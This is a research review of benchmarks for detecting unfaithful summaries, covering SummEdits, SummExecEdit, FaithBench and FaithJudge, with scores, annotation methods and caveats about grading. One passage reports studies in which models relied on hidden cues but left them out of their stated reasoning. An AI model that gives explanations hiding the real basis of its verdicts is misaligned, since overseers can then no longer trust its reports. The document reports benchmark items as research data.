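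*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested finer variations in the help raters received. Raters checked sentences written by Gemini against the web, which tests whether they are true rather than whether they are faithful to a source. The study focused on 280 sentences for which the checking model had low confidence. On these, the model was right 60% of the time and unaided raters were right 69% of the time.

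Of nine kinds of help, only search results with selected quotes significantly improved accuracy, to 73%. With this help, raters improved from 71% to 79% on sentences the model itself had judged correctly, and did no worse on those it had misjudged. When the researchers added the model's reasoning and verdict, raters reached about 85% on the sentences the model had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unaided raters on those it had misjudged, which cancelled the gain. Showing raters two opposing arguments, as in a debate, neither helped nor harmed their accuracy.

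Other studies disagree about how much explanations mislead people. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at items on which a model had low confidence. One form of help that showed people the model's outputs raised their accuracy by 17 points where the model was right, but did not significantly raise it where the model was wrong.

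However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found in a fact-checking study that explanations did not increase over-reliance. Participants often used evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. The results may differ partly because the people given explanations in Irons and colleagues' study had no article to consult.

Experience also matters. When Jain and colleagues repeated their test with raters who had gained more practice, the quotes no longer helped, and showing the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made the raters do worse than they would have alone. Yet OpenAI's labellers, who came from the same pool that had written thousands of critiques for the training data, still found more flaws with help.

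## SummEdits: detecting small edits to correct summaries

Because OpenAI's flaws were planted, researchers knew what was wrong with each summary, but a labeller had to invent every flaw. In May 2023, Laban and colleagues at the software company Salesforce published a cheaper method, in which a language model makes small changes to a correct summary and a person labels the results. They used it to build SummEdits, a test of 6,348 summaries. Most of the models they tried did little better than guessing, but GPT-4 did much better and came close to human performance when it could also see the original summary.

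### How the researchers made the test

For earlier benchmarks, annotators usually read a whole document and judged a whole summary, which was slow and led to frequent disagreement. Laban and colleagues divided the work into three steps:

1. An annotator reads a document and a summary of it, the seed summary, and checks the summary for unsupported statements and bad writing. If the annotator finds either, the researchers discard the summary. Only 58% passed.
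2. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, writes about 30 versions of the seed summary, each with a few words changed.
3. The same annotator labels each version consistent (faithful), inconsistent (unfaithful) or borderline. The researchers drop the borderline versions, about 6% of the total.

The project's code page, Salesforce's *Factual Consistency in Summarization* (2023), lists separate prompts for harmless edits and for edits that introduce an error. The annotator still decides the label, so it doesn't matter if the model fails to follow the prompt.

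One source is a short chat in which Ann asks Mike to buy butter, then checks the fridge and tells him there is some milk. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reprints four edited summaries of this chat. Two are faithful but stilted, and in one of them Ann asks Mike to "acquire" butter. The other two are unfaithful. In one she asks for ghee, and in the other she asks for unsalted butter and finds no milk.

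Labeling took little effort because the annotator had already read the document and knew that the seed summary was correct. The annotator only had to check whether a small edit had made it wrong. On average, an edit inserted 3.6 words and deleted 3.5. To label the ghee version, for example, the annotator only had to decide whether ghee is the same thing as butter.

Annotating the whole benchmark cost about $3,000 and took around 150 hours, or under a minute and a half per summary. FRANK's creators estimated that annotating each summary in their earlier benchmark took 30 minutes. Laban and colleagues calculated that adding a new type of text would cost about $6,000 with FRANK's method and $300 with their own.

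Small edits also made it easier for annotators to agree. According to the conference version of *SUMMEDITS* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023), more than one annotator labelled 1,419 of the summaries. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.82 when all three labels counted and 0.92 without the summaries that any annotator had called borderline. The higher figure therefore describes a test made up of clear cases, whereas a detector in real use also has to judge unclear ones.

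The summaries cover ten types of text, from US bills to Shakespeare scenes. About 37% are faithful. All are in English, and most of the sources are under 2,000 words.

A detector can't pass the test by measuring how heavily a summary was edited, because faithful versions had an average of 3.6 words inserted and 3.7 deleted, and unfaithful versions 3.6 and 3.4. Other clues could remain, such as the odd synonyms GPT-3.5-turbo used when it had to change the words but keep the meaning. The researchers also warned that using one model for all the edits might favour similar models. They had tried several others, but most rewrote the summary completely instead of making small changes.

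### Which models were near chance

Laban and colleagues gave every language model the same short instruction, without examples. Balanced accuracy ranged from 51.9% for Davinci-001, an early version of GPT-3, to 82.4% for GPT-4. Claude v1.3 scored 59.8% and GPT-3.5-turbo 71.3%. The researchers estimated human performance at 90.9%.

Six of the ten language models scored between 51.9% and 63.7%. The other four, PaLM 2 (69.0%), Davinci-003 (70.7%), GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, were the only ones to beat QAFactEval, a much smaller question-based detector that scored 65.7%. The paper's abstract describes most language models as "close to random chance", which is reasonable for the weaker models but not for the strongest, since even 63.7% is clearly better than guessing.

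The share of models that scored near chance also depends on which models were tested. The researchers had excluded seven language models that scored no more than 60% on an easier test with planted errors. Including them would probably have raised that share.

Some of the low scores may also be due to the prompt. On the easier test, Claude v1.3 scored 76.4% with a plain instruction and 83.9% when the prompt included a few examples. GPT-4 scored 91.3% with a plain instruction but 66.3% when told to act as a journalist checking facts. Claude's 59.8% on SummEdits came from one prompt, so a different prompt might have raised it.

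Many of the unfaithful summaries contained more than one kind of error, which made them easier to catch. The detectors' average balanced accuracy was 59.2% for summaries with one kind of error and 74.1% for those with four. GPT-4's score rose from 81.0% to 94.3%. The researchers suggested that a harder test could use one kind of edit at a time. The best model scored about 73% on a later, harder benchmark, *SummExecEdit* (2024).

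### Showing GPT-4 the seed summary

GPT-4 might have missed an error because it didn't understand that an edit changed the meaning, or because it never compared the edited words with the right part of the source. To find out how much knowing the original wording would help, Laban and colleagues added the seed summary to the end of the source document. In the butter example, the source would then end with the same sentence GPT-4 had to judge, but with "butter" instead of "ghee".

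GPT-4's score rose from 82.4% to 88.9%. The table shows balanced accuracy for each type of text, starting with the largest gain.

| Type of text | Summaries | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the seed summary | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bills | 853 | 63.6% | 71.1% | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| Shakespeare scenes | 814 | 68.1% | 84.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Meetings | 431 | 69.2% | 80.4% | 89.9% | 90.7% |
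| Podcasts | 500 | 68.4% | 83.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| News | 819 | 74.5% | 83.3% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Research abstracts | 466 | 75.6% | 82.4% | 86.3% | 89.3% |
| Company earnings calls | 668 | 78.9% | 88.0% | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| Sales calls | 520 | 79.7% | 87.6% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| Chats | 664 | 69.1% | 82.9% | 86.3% | 89.4% |
| Sales emails | 613 | 65.5% | 80.1% | 83.5% | 87.4% |
| All | 6,348 | 71.3% | 82.4% | 88.9% | 90.9% |

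This suggests that GPT-4 mainly had trouble finding what to check. Once it had the original wording to compare, it could usually tell whether a change mattered. The results across types of text mostly fit this explanation. The seed summary added 14 points on bills and 12 on Shakespeare, where the relevant passage can be hard to find or follow, but less than four on chats, abstracts and emails, which are short. Earnings calls are an exception, since they tend to be long but also gained less than four points.

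However, the seed summary shows which words have changed and also restates the relevant facts in almost the same form as the summary under test. A model could get most answers right by comparing the two summaries and ignoring the document. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-4 had struggled to pick out the suspicious words, locate the evidence or interpret it. A detector also wouldn't have a seed summary in practice, because anyone who already had a verified summary would use it.

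The experiment also narrows the gap between GPT-4 and people. Laban and colleagues described GPT-4 as 8% below human performance, but the human score comes from annotators who had seen the seed summary. Every annotator checked it first, then labelled the edits on a screen that showed the inserted and deleted words. The fairer comparison is therefore between 90.9% for people and 88.9% for GPT-4 with the seed summary. The researchers did not measure how well people detect the edits without seeing the seed summary, so SummEdits doesn't show that people are better than GPT-4 at that task.

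### ChatGPT as a writer and as a detector

SummEdits contains one direct comparison between writing and detecting. It used ChatGPT to write the seed summaries for podcasts, Shakespeare scenes, earnings calls, sales calls and sales emails, because good existing summaries were not available. Annotators found 17.8% of these summaries unfaithful in the first step of the protocol. As a detector, ChatGPT had a balanced accuracy of 71.3% over the whole benchmark and an average of 72.1% over those five types of text.

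ChatGPT wrote faithful summaries 82.2% of the time and judged faithfulness correctly 71.3% of the time, but these figures aren't on a common scale, so the 11-point gap doesn't show that it was better at writing. The same is true of GPT-3.5-Turbo's two scores on TofuEval.

A detector that approved all of ChatGPT's seed summaries would be right 82.2% of the time, which is higher than 71.3%, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

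The writing figure also depends on the length of the summaries, since a single error makes a whole summary unfaithful. If each sentence had a 5% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, the share of four-sentence summaries with at least one would be:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

The same writer would have an error rate of 5% per sentence and 18.5% per summary, so subtracting a detection score from the writing score would give a different result for each rate.

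SummEdits also doesn't test detectors on the errors that models make when writing summaries. The researchers discarded the unfaithful seed summaries before making any edits, so the errors in the benchmark are ones that GPT-3.5-turbo introduced while editing, mostly because it was asked to. Errors that a model makes when asked for an accurate summary may be easier or harder to detect. Laban and colleagues say that, because the test summaries are artificial, the benchmark can't be used to directly measure how faithful different summarisers are.

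Even a fair comparison in which the detector had the lower score would not mean that the detector was useless to the writer. Suppose ChatGPT could judge 71.3% of its own faithful summaries and 71.3% of its own unfaithful ones correctly. Out of 1,000 summaries, 178 would be unfaithful and 822 faithful, and the detector would sort them as follows:

| | Detector approves | Detector rejects |
|---|---|---|
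| Faithful summaries | 586 | 236 |
| Unfaithful summaries | 51 | 127 |

Of the 637 approved summaries, 51 (8%) would be unfaithful. The detector would more than halve the error rate, but it would also reject 236 good summaries. In the terms of OpenAI's 2022 study, this model would have a positive writing–detecting gap. SummEdits did not test how well ChatGPT detected its own accidental errors, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT could improve its summaries this way.

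The 17.8% is also imprecise. SummEdits collected about 40 documents for each type of text, so the figure comes from roughly 200 summaries, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 13% to 23%. ChatGPT also wrote the fictional sales calls and emails itself, and its error rate on them may differ from its error rate on real documents.

### Scores since 2023

Other models had begun to catch up with GPT-4 by the end of 2023, but none had passed it. Salesforce last added a model to its results table in December 2023. In that table, Gemini Pro scored 75.5% and Claude 2.1 scored 74.4%, while GPT-4 scored 82.1%, slightly below its figure in the paper. The small open models Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B scored much lower, at 57.8% and 50.4%. All of these models are now obsolete, so their scores don't show what current systems can do.

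Scores for newer models are scarce, partly because researchers have adapted the data for other purposes. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) used the 819 news summaries to test whether models could correct errors using search engines. *PrefixNLI* (2025) used partial SummEdits summaries to test whether a detector could identify an error as soon as it appeared.

The best recent evidence comes from Asgari and colleagues, who tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 146 summaries of chats and meetings, half of them faithful. When the model gave only a verdict, it accepted 91.1% of the faithful summaries and rejected 76.0% of the unfaithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 83.6%. In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 81.7% on the same two types of text.

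This comparison is weak evidence that models have made very little progress in three years, because the researchers used a different prompt and a small sample of the original summaries. With only 73 summaries of each kind, chance alone could move the score by about six points in either direction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is also not the strongest model of 2026. Still, the result shows that a recent model can miss about a quarter of these edits when prompted only for a verdict.

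Asgari and colleagues then gave the model checklists and counted a summary as faithful only if it passed every check. The checks included whether names and numbers were exactly right and whether the summary presented a suggestion as a firm decision.

| Method | Faithful summaries accepted | Unfaithful summaries rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 91.1% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
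| 3 checks | 86.3% | 77.4% | 81.9% |
| 6 checks | 79.5% | 80.8% | 80.2% |
| 10 checks | 76.7% | 83.6% | 80.2% |

Longer checklists caught more errors but also rejected more faithful summaries, so balanced accuracy fell slightly. A developer who mainly wants to avoid missing errors might still prefer ten checks.

Some of the wrong verdicts came from a stricter standard than the annotators used, not from misunderstanding the source. The researchers showed Claude Opus 5.5 the correct labels for 46 of the summaries and had it revise the ten checks. It relaxed several because the annotators had accepted brief interpretations, such as a remark on what a set of ratings suggested. On the other 100 summaries, balanced accuracy rose from about 76% to 80%. When Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the new checklist without the labels, it made the checks strict again, and the share of faithful summaries accepted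 fell from 78.4% to 54.9%.

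## Detecting an error versus explaining it

SummEdits scores only the verdict, so a model can get full credit for being right for the wrong reason. Researchers have asked models to explain their verdicts and graded the explanations to see how often that happens. In 2023, most models rarely gave a correct explanation. Stronger models have since explained most of the errors they caught, and many lost more points by missing errors than by misdescribing them.

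### Grading 3,600 explanations

Before building SummEdits, Laban and colleagues tested language models on FactCC, an older set of news sentences that includes the flawed one about Mary Berry. They picked 150 sentences by hand, 25 correct and 125 with a planted error (a swapped date, name, number or pronoun, or a negation). When a model rejected a flawed sentence, an annotator graded its explanation without knowing which model had written it. The annotators graded more than 3,600 explanations from sixteen models. Their agreement on about 200 of these was 0.72 (Cohen's kappa).

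An explanation counted as entirely correct only if it described the error and added no false or irrelevant complaint. The annotators rated Claude v1.3's explanation of the Berry sentence partially correct because it identified the wrong pronoun but also flagged the statement that Berry had cited loyalty to the BBC, which the article confirms.

Nine of the sixteen models gave a correct explanation less than 10% of the time. Only GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and Google's Bard did so more than half the time.

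The low rates have several causes. The seven models that Laban and colleagues later excluded from SummEdits did little better than guessing, so many of their correct verdicts were probably guesses with no reasoning to explain. Others, such as Davinci-002, often gave no explanation even though the prompt asked for one, so it is unclear whether they had detected the error. MPT-7B-Chat and Dolly tended to give plausible but false explanations. Laban and colleagues considered this worse than giving no explanation, because it can mislead the reader.

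GPT-3.5-turbo was 5 to 10 points more accurate than Claude v1.3 but gave almost half as many correct explanations. Averaged over all prompts, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 87% of the correct sentences and Claude 72%, but Claude caught 84% of the flawed ones and GPT-3.5-turbo 78%. GPT-3.5-turbo's higher accuracy therefore came entirely from correct sentences, which the explanation study left out. But Claude's six-point lead in catching errors is far too small to account for how many more correct explanations it gave, so GPT-3.5-turbo must often have rejected a flawed sentence without identifying the flaw.

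In a further test, the models had to look for one kind of error and ignore the rest. Each kind made up a fifth of the flawed sentences, so a model that flagged every flawed sentence would be right 20% of the time. When asked to find only pronoun errors, GPT-4 caught 96% of them, but just 19.8% of its flags were right. Either it couldn't tell the kinds apart or it didn't follow the instruction. The second seems more likely, since GPT-4 could usually describe an error when asked an open question.

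### Replacing one phrase

In December 2024, three Salesforce researchers, including Laban, published *SummExecEdit*, which they revised in 2025. They meant each unfaithful summary to contain only one subtle error, unlike those in SummEdits.

To create an error, a model returns a phrase copied exactly from a correct summary, a replacement for it, and a short explanation of why the new version is wrong. A program then makes the swap, which is why the researchers call this an executable edit. In the chat about butter, for example, a model might replace "asks" with "reminds" and explain that Ann never mentioned butter before. The prompt ruled out easy errors such as negations, antonyms, and random changes to names, dates or numbers.

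In a pilot, the researchers compared replacing a phrase with having the model rewrite the whole summary while changing at most five words. They checked by hand whether each edit changed only one thing, made the summary unfaithful, was subtle, and came with a correct explanation. Of Claude 3 Opus's phrase replacements, 49% passed all four checks, compared with 30% of its rewrites. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 44% and 21%.

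The improvement from phrase replacements was mainly in subtlety, but the rewrites were slightly more likely to change only one thing. Isolating a phrase may not explain all of the improvement, because the prompt for phrase replacements, unlike the prompt for rewrites, also referred the model to examples of good errors.

For the full benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus each made six edits per summary. GPT-4 Turbo then removed any remaining changes of date or number and any antonyms, which left 2,121 unfaithful summaries. The researchers added 2,120 faithful ones from SummEdits, for a total of 4,241. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of more than twenty models, at 73.7%, and 60 of the unfaithful summaries were missed by every model.

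### The joint score

The models gave a verdict and, if they rejected the summary, an explanation. GPT-4o graded each explanation as correct (1), partially correct (½) or incorrect (0). For an unfaithful summary, let *d* be 1 if the model rejects it and 0 if it doesn't, and let *e* be the grade:

joint score = average of *d* × *e* over all unfaithful summaries

A model that rejects a summary for the wrong reason scores zero for that summary. Claude 3 Opus had the best joint score, about 0.49. It rejected 67% of the unfaithful summaries, and its explanations of those averaged 0.73 (0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49). Explanations could earn half marks, so this score doesn't mean that it fully explained 49% of the errors.

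The table shows eight of the models. The share of faithful summaries each model accepted is estimated from its overall accuracy. The results in the last column come from a prompt stating that every summary contained an error and asking only for the explanation.

| Model | Unfaithful summaries rejected | Faithful summaries accepted | Explanation score | Joint score | Explanation score when told of an error |
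|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 67% | 75% | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73% | 73% | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 74% | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58% | 88% | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43% | 95% | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | 94% | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 68% | 49% | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 20% | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

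The explanations show which models were guessing when they rejected a summary. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about as many unfaithful summaries as Claude 3 Opus, but it also rejected half of the faithful ones, and its explanations were much worse. Llama 3.1 8B rejected nearly every summary, and its explanations seldom identified the actual error.

The stronger models usually lost more points by missing errors than by explaining them badly. Out of a possible 1 point, Claude 3 Opus lost 0.33 by accepting unfaithful summaries and 0.18 by explaining errors badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 0.46 by accepting unfaithful summaries and 0.17 through bad explanations. GPT-4o lost about the same amount in each way.

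However, the joint score ignores faithful summaries, which is a serious flaw. If GPT-4 Turbo rejected every summary and explained the errors as well as it did when told they were there, it would be useless as a detector, with a balanced accuracy of 50%, but its joint score would be 0.71, far above the record. Conversely, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model, but it ranks below several less accurate ones because it leaned toward accepting summaries.

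The explanation score is also hard to compare across models, because each model is graded only on the errors it caught. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored a high 0.89, but it flagged so few summaries that it may have caught mainly the obvious errors. When it had to explain every error, it scored 0.65, slightly below Claude 3 Opus.

### Errors that models can describe but don't report

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's joint score was 0.37, but it scored 0.71 when told that each summary contained an error. It could therefore describe many errors in summaries that it had accepted. The hint helped, since a model that is told there is an error can keep looking until it finds the most suspicious phrase, but these errors weren't beyond the model's understanding.

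*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, by Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), also suggests that a model asked for a verdict misses errors it could have described. They asked four models to describe every error in summaries with naturally occurring errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, describing 67% of the errors. Of its error reports, 66% were correct, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. Unlike the joint score, F1 penalises false reports.

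When Claude had to give a verdict first, and list errors only if that verdict was "inconsistent", it found 51% of the errors instead of 67%. A larger share of the errors it reported were real (76%), but its F1 score fell to 0.61. All four models were also better at telling faithful from unfaithful summaries when they listed errors than when they answered yes or no. The researchers say this may be because having to list every error makes a model read more thoroughly.

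In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that models chose better by detecting errors than by writing critiques. Their detector only had to rank two summaries, which a model that rarely flags errors can do while accepting both. This may explain why the results here seem to contradict theirs.

The joint score can't show whether detecting an error or explaining it is harder either. It credits an explanation only when the verdict is correct, so it can never exceed the share of errors detected. The critique–detection gap was not limited in this way.

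### How far to trust the scores

The faithful summaries in *SummExecEdit* were ones GPT-3.5-turbo had edited for SummEdits, while newer models made the unfaithful ones. A detector trained on the benchmark could therefore learn to recognise which model edited a summary instead of whether it contains an error. The tested models had no such training, but they may have rejected some faithful summaries because the wording was stilted. SummEdits largely avoided this problem by using the same model to edit both kinds.

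Some of the summaries labelled unfaithful may actually be faithful. People labelled the SummEdits items, but the researchers describe only an automatic filter for the new ones. Of the phrase replacements in the pilot that changed one thing, annotators judged that 6% of GPT-4 Turbo's and 8% of Claude 3 Opus's left the summary faithful. At those rates, about 150 of the 2,121 labels would be wrong, and a model would lose points for correctly accepting those summaries.

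The grading is a bigger concern. GPT-4o was given only the model's explanation and a reference explanation written by the model that made the error. The researchers chose this method because it agreed best with human graders (a correlation of 0.83). When GPT-4o had the document and the summary but no reference explanation, the correlation was 0.60.

But a grader can rank explanations much as people do and still be too strict. People gave 29 of Claude 3 Opus's explanations an average of 0.90, while GPT-4o gave the full set an average of 0.73. People gave 28 of GPT-4o's own explanations an average of 0.82, compared with 0.63 from GPT-4o. The hand-graded samples are small, but the human average was higher for all fourteen models that had them. If 0.90 is right for Claude 3 Opus, its joint score would be about 0.60 instead of 0.49.

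The researchers also sorted 350 faulty explanations by their main fault:

| Fault | Share of faulty explanations |
|---|---|
| Blames an unrelated part of the summary or document | 45.4% |
| Describes the error but adds irrelevant complaints | 28.9% |
| Complains about missing details | 15.4% |
| Is vague or incomplete | 10.3% |

The 45.4% is therefore a share of the faulty explanations, not of all explanations. Some of the hand-graded explanations came from models that had been told there was an error. Those models had to identify some error, so a wrong explanation from them doesn't show that they detected the error for the wrong reason. Different models tended to make similar mistakes on the same summary, which suggests that some errors are hard to explain regardless of the model.

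Even a correct explanation may not be the reason for the verdict. The *SummExecEdit* prompt required the model to give its verdict before its explanation. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models relied on hidden cues to answer questions but left those cues out of their reasoning. This matters little to a person checking a summary, because a correct explanation is useful wherever it came from, but it matters more to a developer who wants to predict which errors the detector will catch.

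### Newer models

Tests of newer models measure parts of the joint score, or measure it on other tasks. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to grade explanations for how readable, helpful and informative they were. GPT-5.2 averaged 94 out of 100, compared with 84 for GPT-4o. But GPT-4.1 graded only explanations that came with a correct verdict, so missed errors did not lower a model's score.

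Si and colleagues also trained a small detector to explain its verdicts. They rewarded the detector when a weaker model reached the correct verdict after reading its explanation. This raised the explanation score from 84.7 to 90.4 and slightly improved detection. However, an explanation that argues persuasively for the correct verdict could earn the reward even if the reason it gives is wrong.

Other researchers ask models to mark the unsupported words. This tests whether a model can locate an error, but not whether it can explain what is wrong. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) found that GPT-5-mini had an F1 score of 0.73 for identifying unfaithful sentences in summaries, but 0.50 for identifying the exact words. Some of that drop comes from disagreement about where an error begins and ends. Across all the benchmark's tasks, the model marked at least part of 75% of the passages that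 people had marked. *HalluPeer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 0.58 on errors in scientific peer reviews when approximate matches counted, and 0.46 when only exact matches did.

The closest equivalent to a joint score for a newer model comes from answers to exam-style questions. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models by showing them a correct answer beside one with a planted error and asking which was better and why. On 245 hard pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly 89.7% of the time. Another model judged that its explanation supported the choice in 85.7% of those cases, for a joint rate of 76.9%. GPT-4o-mini's joint rate was 20.3%, mainly because it rarely chose correctly.

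Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate is much higher than the best joint score on *SummExecEdit*, but the model had the correct answer for comparison. GPT-4 had similar help on SummEdits from a seed summary, which raised its score. The figure for explanations is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 100%.

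## Detecting the errors models make when they summarise

In SummEdits and SummExecEdit, models put errors into correct summaries on request. In practice, though, a detector has to catch the errors models make by accident while trying to summarise accurately. Most detectors did little better than guessing on FaithBench, a test built from accidental errors, but its source texts were chosen because detectors disagreed about their summaries. Several of the same detectors scored around 80% on accidental errors in other datasets.

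### How FaithBench was made

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral 7B, from eight families. Many of the researchers worked at Vectara, which sells a tool for detecting unfaithful text. The models summarised short passages, half of them under about 184 words, from older collections of news articles and fact-checking material.

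Some passages were meant to mislead the models. One mentioned "Hourglass", a song by the electronic duo Disclosure, and then *Hourglass*, an album by the singer James Taylor. GPT-4o wrote that the song was on the album, a claim that isn't in the passage.

To save the annotators from labelling obvious cases, the researchers first ran the summaries through five detectors (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the smaller models TrueTeacher, True-NLI and HHEM-2.1-Open). They kept passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. They then dropped passages that contained unfamiliar sports terms, stray captions or advertisements, which left 75 passages and 750 summaries.

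Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in this kind of error, marked the unfaithful words in each summary and explained their reasons. At least two of them read each summary. They worked alone at first, and their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, agreement on clear cases was 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The annotators used separate labels for doubtful cases. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* has since examined such cases in summaries by newer models such as GPT-5.

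Bao and colleagues tested twenty combinations of detector and prompt. Fourteen had a balanced accuracy between 48.7% and 56.2%. GPT-4o scored 56.2% with a simple prompt, and OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 61.2%. RAGAS scored highest, at 62.3%. This tool splits a summary into claims and, in this test, used GPT-4o to check them.

RAGAS may often have been right for the wrong reason. Its balanced accuracy on individual sentences was 50.0%, the same as guessing. But the researchers counted any sentence that RAGAS had not explicitly checked as accepted, which could also have lowered the score.

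### What choosing by disagreement does to the scores

Suppose a test contains only summaries on which two detectors disagree. For each unfaithful summary, exactly one detector is right, so if the first catches 70% of them, the second catches the other 30%. The same is true of the faithful summaries. The two balanced accuracies therefore average 50%, however good the detectors are on ordinary summaries.

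FaithBench's rule was looser, because it used five detectors and selected whole passages. Five detectors can split four to one or three to two, so between one and four of them are right about a disputed summary. Up to three summaries of each passage didn't have to be disputed at all. For a passage with exactly seven disputed summaries, the average accuracy of the five detectors could be anywhere in this range:

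lowest: 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 0% = 14%

highest: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 100% = 86%

The rule therefore probably lowered the scores, though it did not force them to 50%. Suppose each of the five detectors judges 80% of ordinary summaries correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. Each would then be right about only 70% or so of the summaries they disagree on, because the selection removes every summary that all five judged correctly.

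Real detectors also make the same mistakes as each other. A copy of FaithBench's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, includes a summary in which Mistral 7B changed a film's "budget" to its "production budget". An annotator marked this as a clear error, since a film's budget may also cover advertising and distribution. TrueTeacher, True-NLI, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o all accepted the summary, and both recorded HHEM-2.1 scores were on the accepting side of 0.5. The detectors apparently agreed on the wrong answer, so disagreement between them can't explain their failure on this summary.

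A later paper by some of the same researchers helps to show how unusual FaithBench is. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran the same detectors on FaithBench and on three other sets of accidental errors: AggreFact, RAGTruth and TofuEval. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy on FaithBench and its average across the other three sets.

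| Detector | Helped choose FaithBench's passages | Other three sets | FaithBench | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 82.4% | 62.5% | 19.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | No | 81.0% | 58.3% | 22.7 |
| o3-mini | No | 80.5% | 63.3% | 17.2 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | No | 79.4% | 55.7% | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 78.0% | 58.8% | 19.2 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Yes | 70.1% | 52.6% | 17.5 |
| TrueTeacher | Yes | 65.5% | 53.3% | 12.2 |

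The chosen passages must be hard for detectors in general, because the four detectors that took no part in the selection lost between 17 and 24 points. If the scores were low only because the passages were chosen for disagreement between detectors, the detectors used in the selection should have lost the most, and they didn't.

The drop of about 20 points can't be attributed entirely to selection, because FaithBench also differs in other ways. Its summaries come from newer models, whose errors may be subtler. AggreFact's summaries come from systems older than ChatGPT, and those in the other two sets come mostly from 2023 models. FaithBench also includes the trap passages.

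Scores also depend on how researchers treat doubtful cases. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the harshest label any annotator had chosen, and counted questionable cases as errors. When Tamber and colleagues used the majority's label and left out doubtful cases, GPT-4o's score with nearly the same prompt rose from 56.2% to 62.5%.

FaithBench is therefore good evidence that detectors share blind spots, but it doesn't measure how often a detector will be wrong on ordinary summaries. GPT-4o's 85.1% on RAGTruth is a better guide for errors made by models of that period. It is close to GPT-4's 82.4% on the planted errors in SummEdits, so being accidental doesn't seem to make errors much harder to detect.

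### FaithJudge: learning from other summaries of the same text

Tamber and colleagues also proposed a better detector, FaithJudge, which uses the annotators' work on other summaries of the same passage. To judge GPT-4o's summary of the "Hourglass" passage, for example, a model would receive:

1. the passage;
2. the other nine models' summaries of it;
3. the words that annotators marked in those nine summaries, with their labels and the related parts of the passage;
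4. GPT-4o's summary, without any labels.

If another model had also put the song on the album, the judge could see that the annotators had marked this as an error. The researchers compared FaithJudge with zero-shot judging, the usual method, in which the judge gets instructions but no labelled examples. They tried three zero-shot prompts, and the table shows the best result for each model on FaithBench.

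| Model acting as judge | Best zero-shot prompt | FaithJudge | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 68.8% | 84.0% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% | 10.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% | 8.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% | −0.1 |

With these examples, o3-mini caught 322 of the 396 clearly unfaithful summaries and accepted 176 of the 203 faithful ones. A gain of 15 points from examples alone suggests the model could understand many of the errors it had missed. GPT-4 improved similarly on SummEdits when it was given the seed summary, which, like the examples, indicated where to look for errors.

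But the examples may have taught the judge how strict these annotators were, which would help even if it had already detected the errors. It may also have learned which passages were difficult. If annotators had rejected eight of the other nine summaries of a passage, the tenth was probably unfaithful too, and a judge could guess that without reading it. Balanced accuracy doesn't prevent this kind of guessing, as Saunders and colleagues pointed out in 2022, but comparing two summaries of the same passage would. Giving the judge labelled summaries of unrelated passages would help to show how much it gains from learning the annotators' standard.

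The gain was also smaller outside FaithBench. On RAGTruth's summaries, o3-mini improved from 80.3% to 84.9%. This may be partly because FaithBench's passages were chosen for being hard for detectors, which leaves a judge more room to improve.

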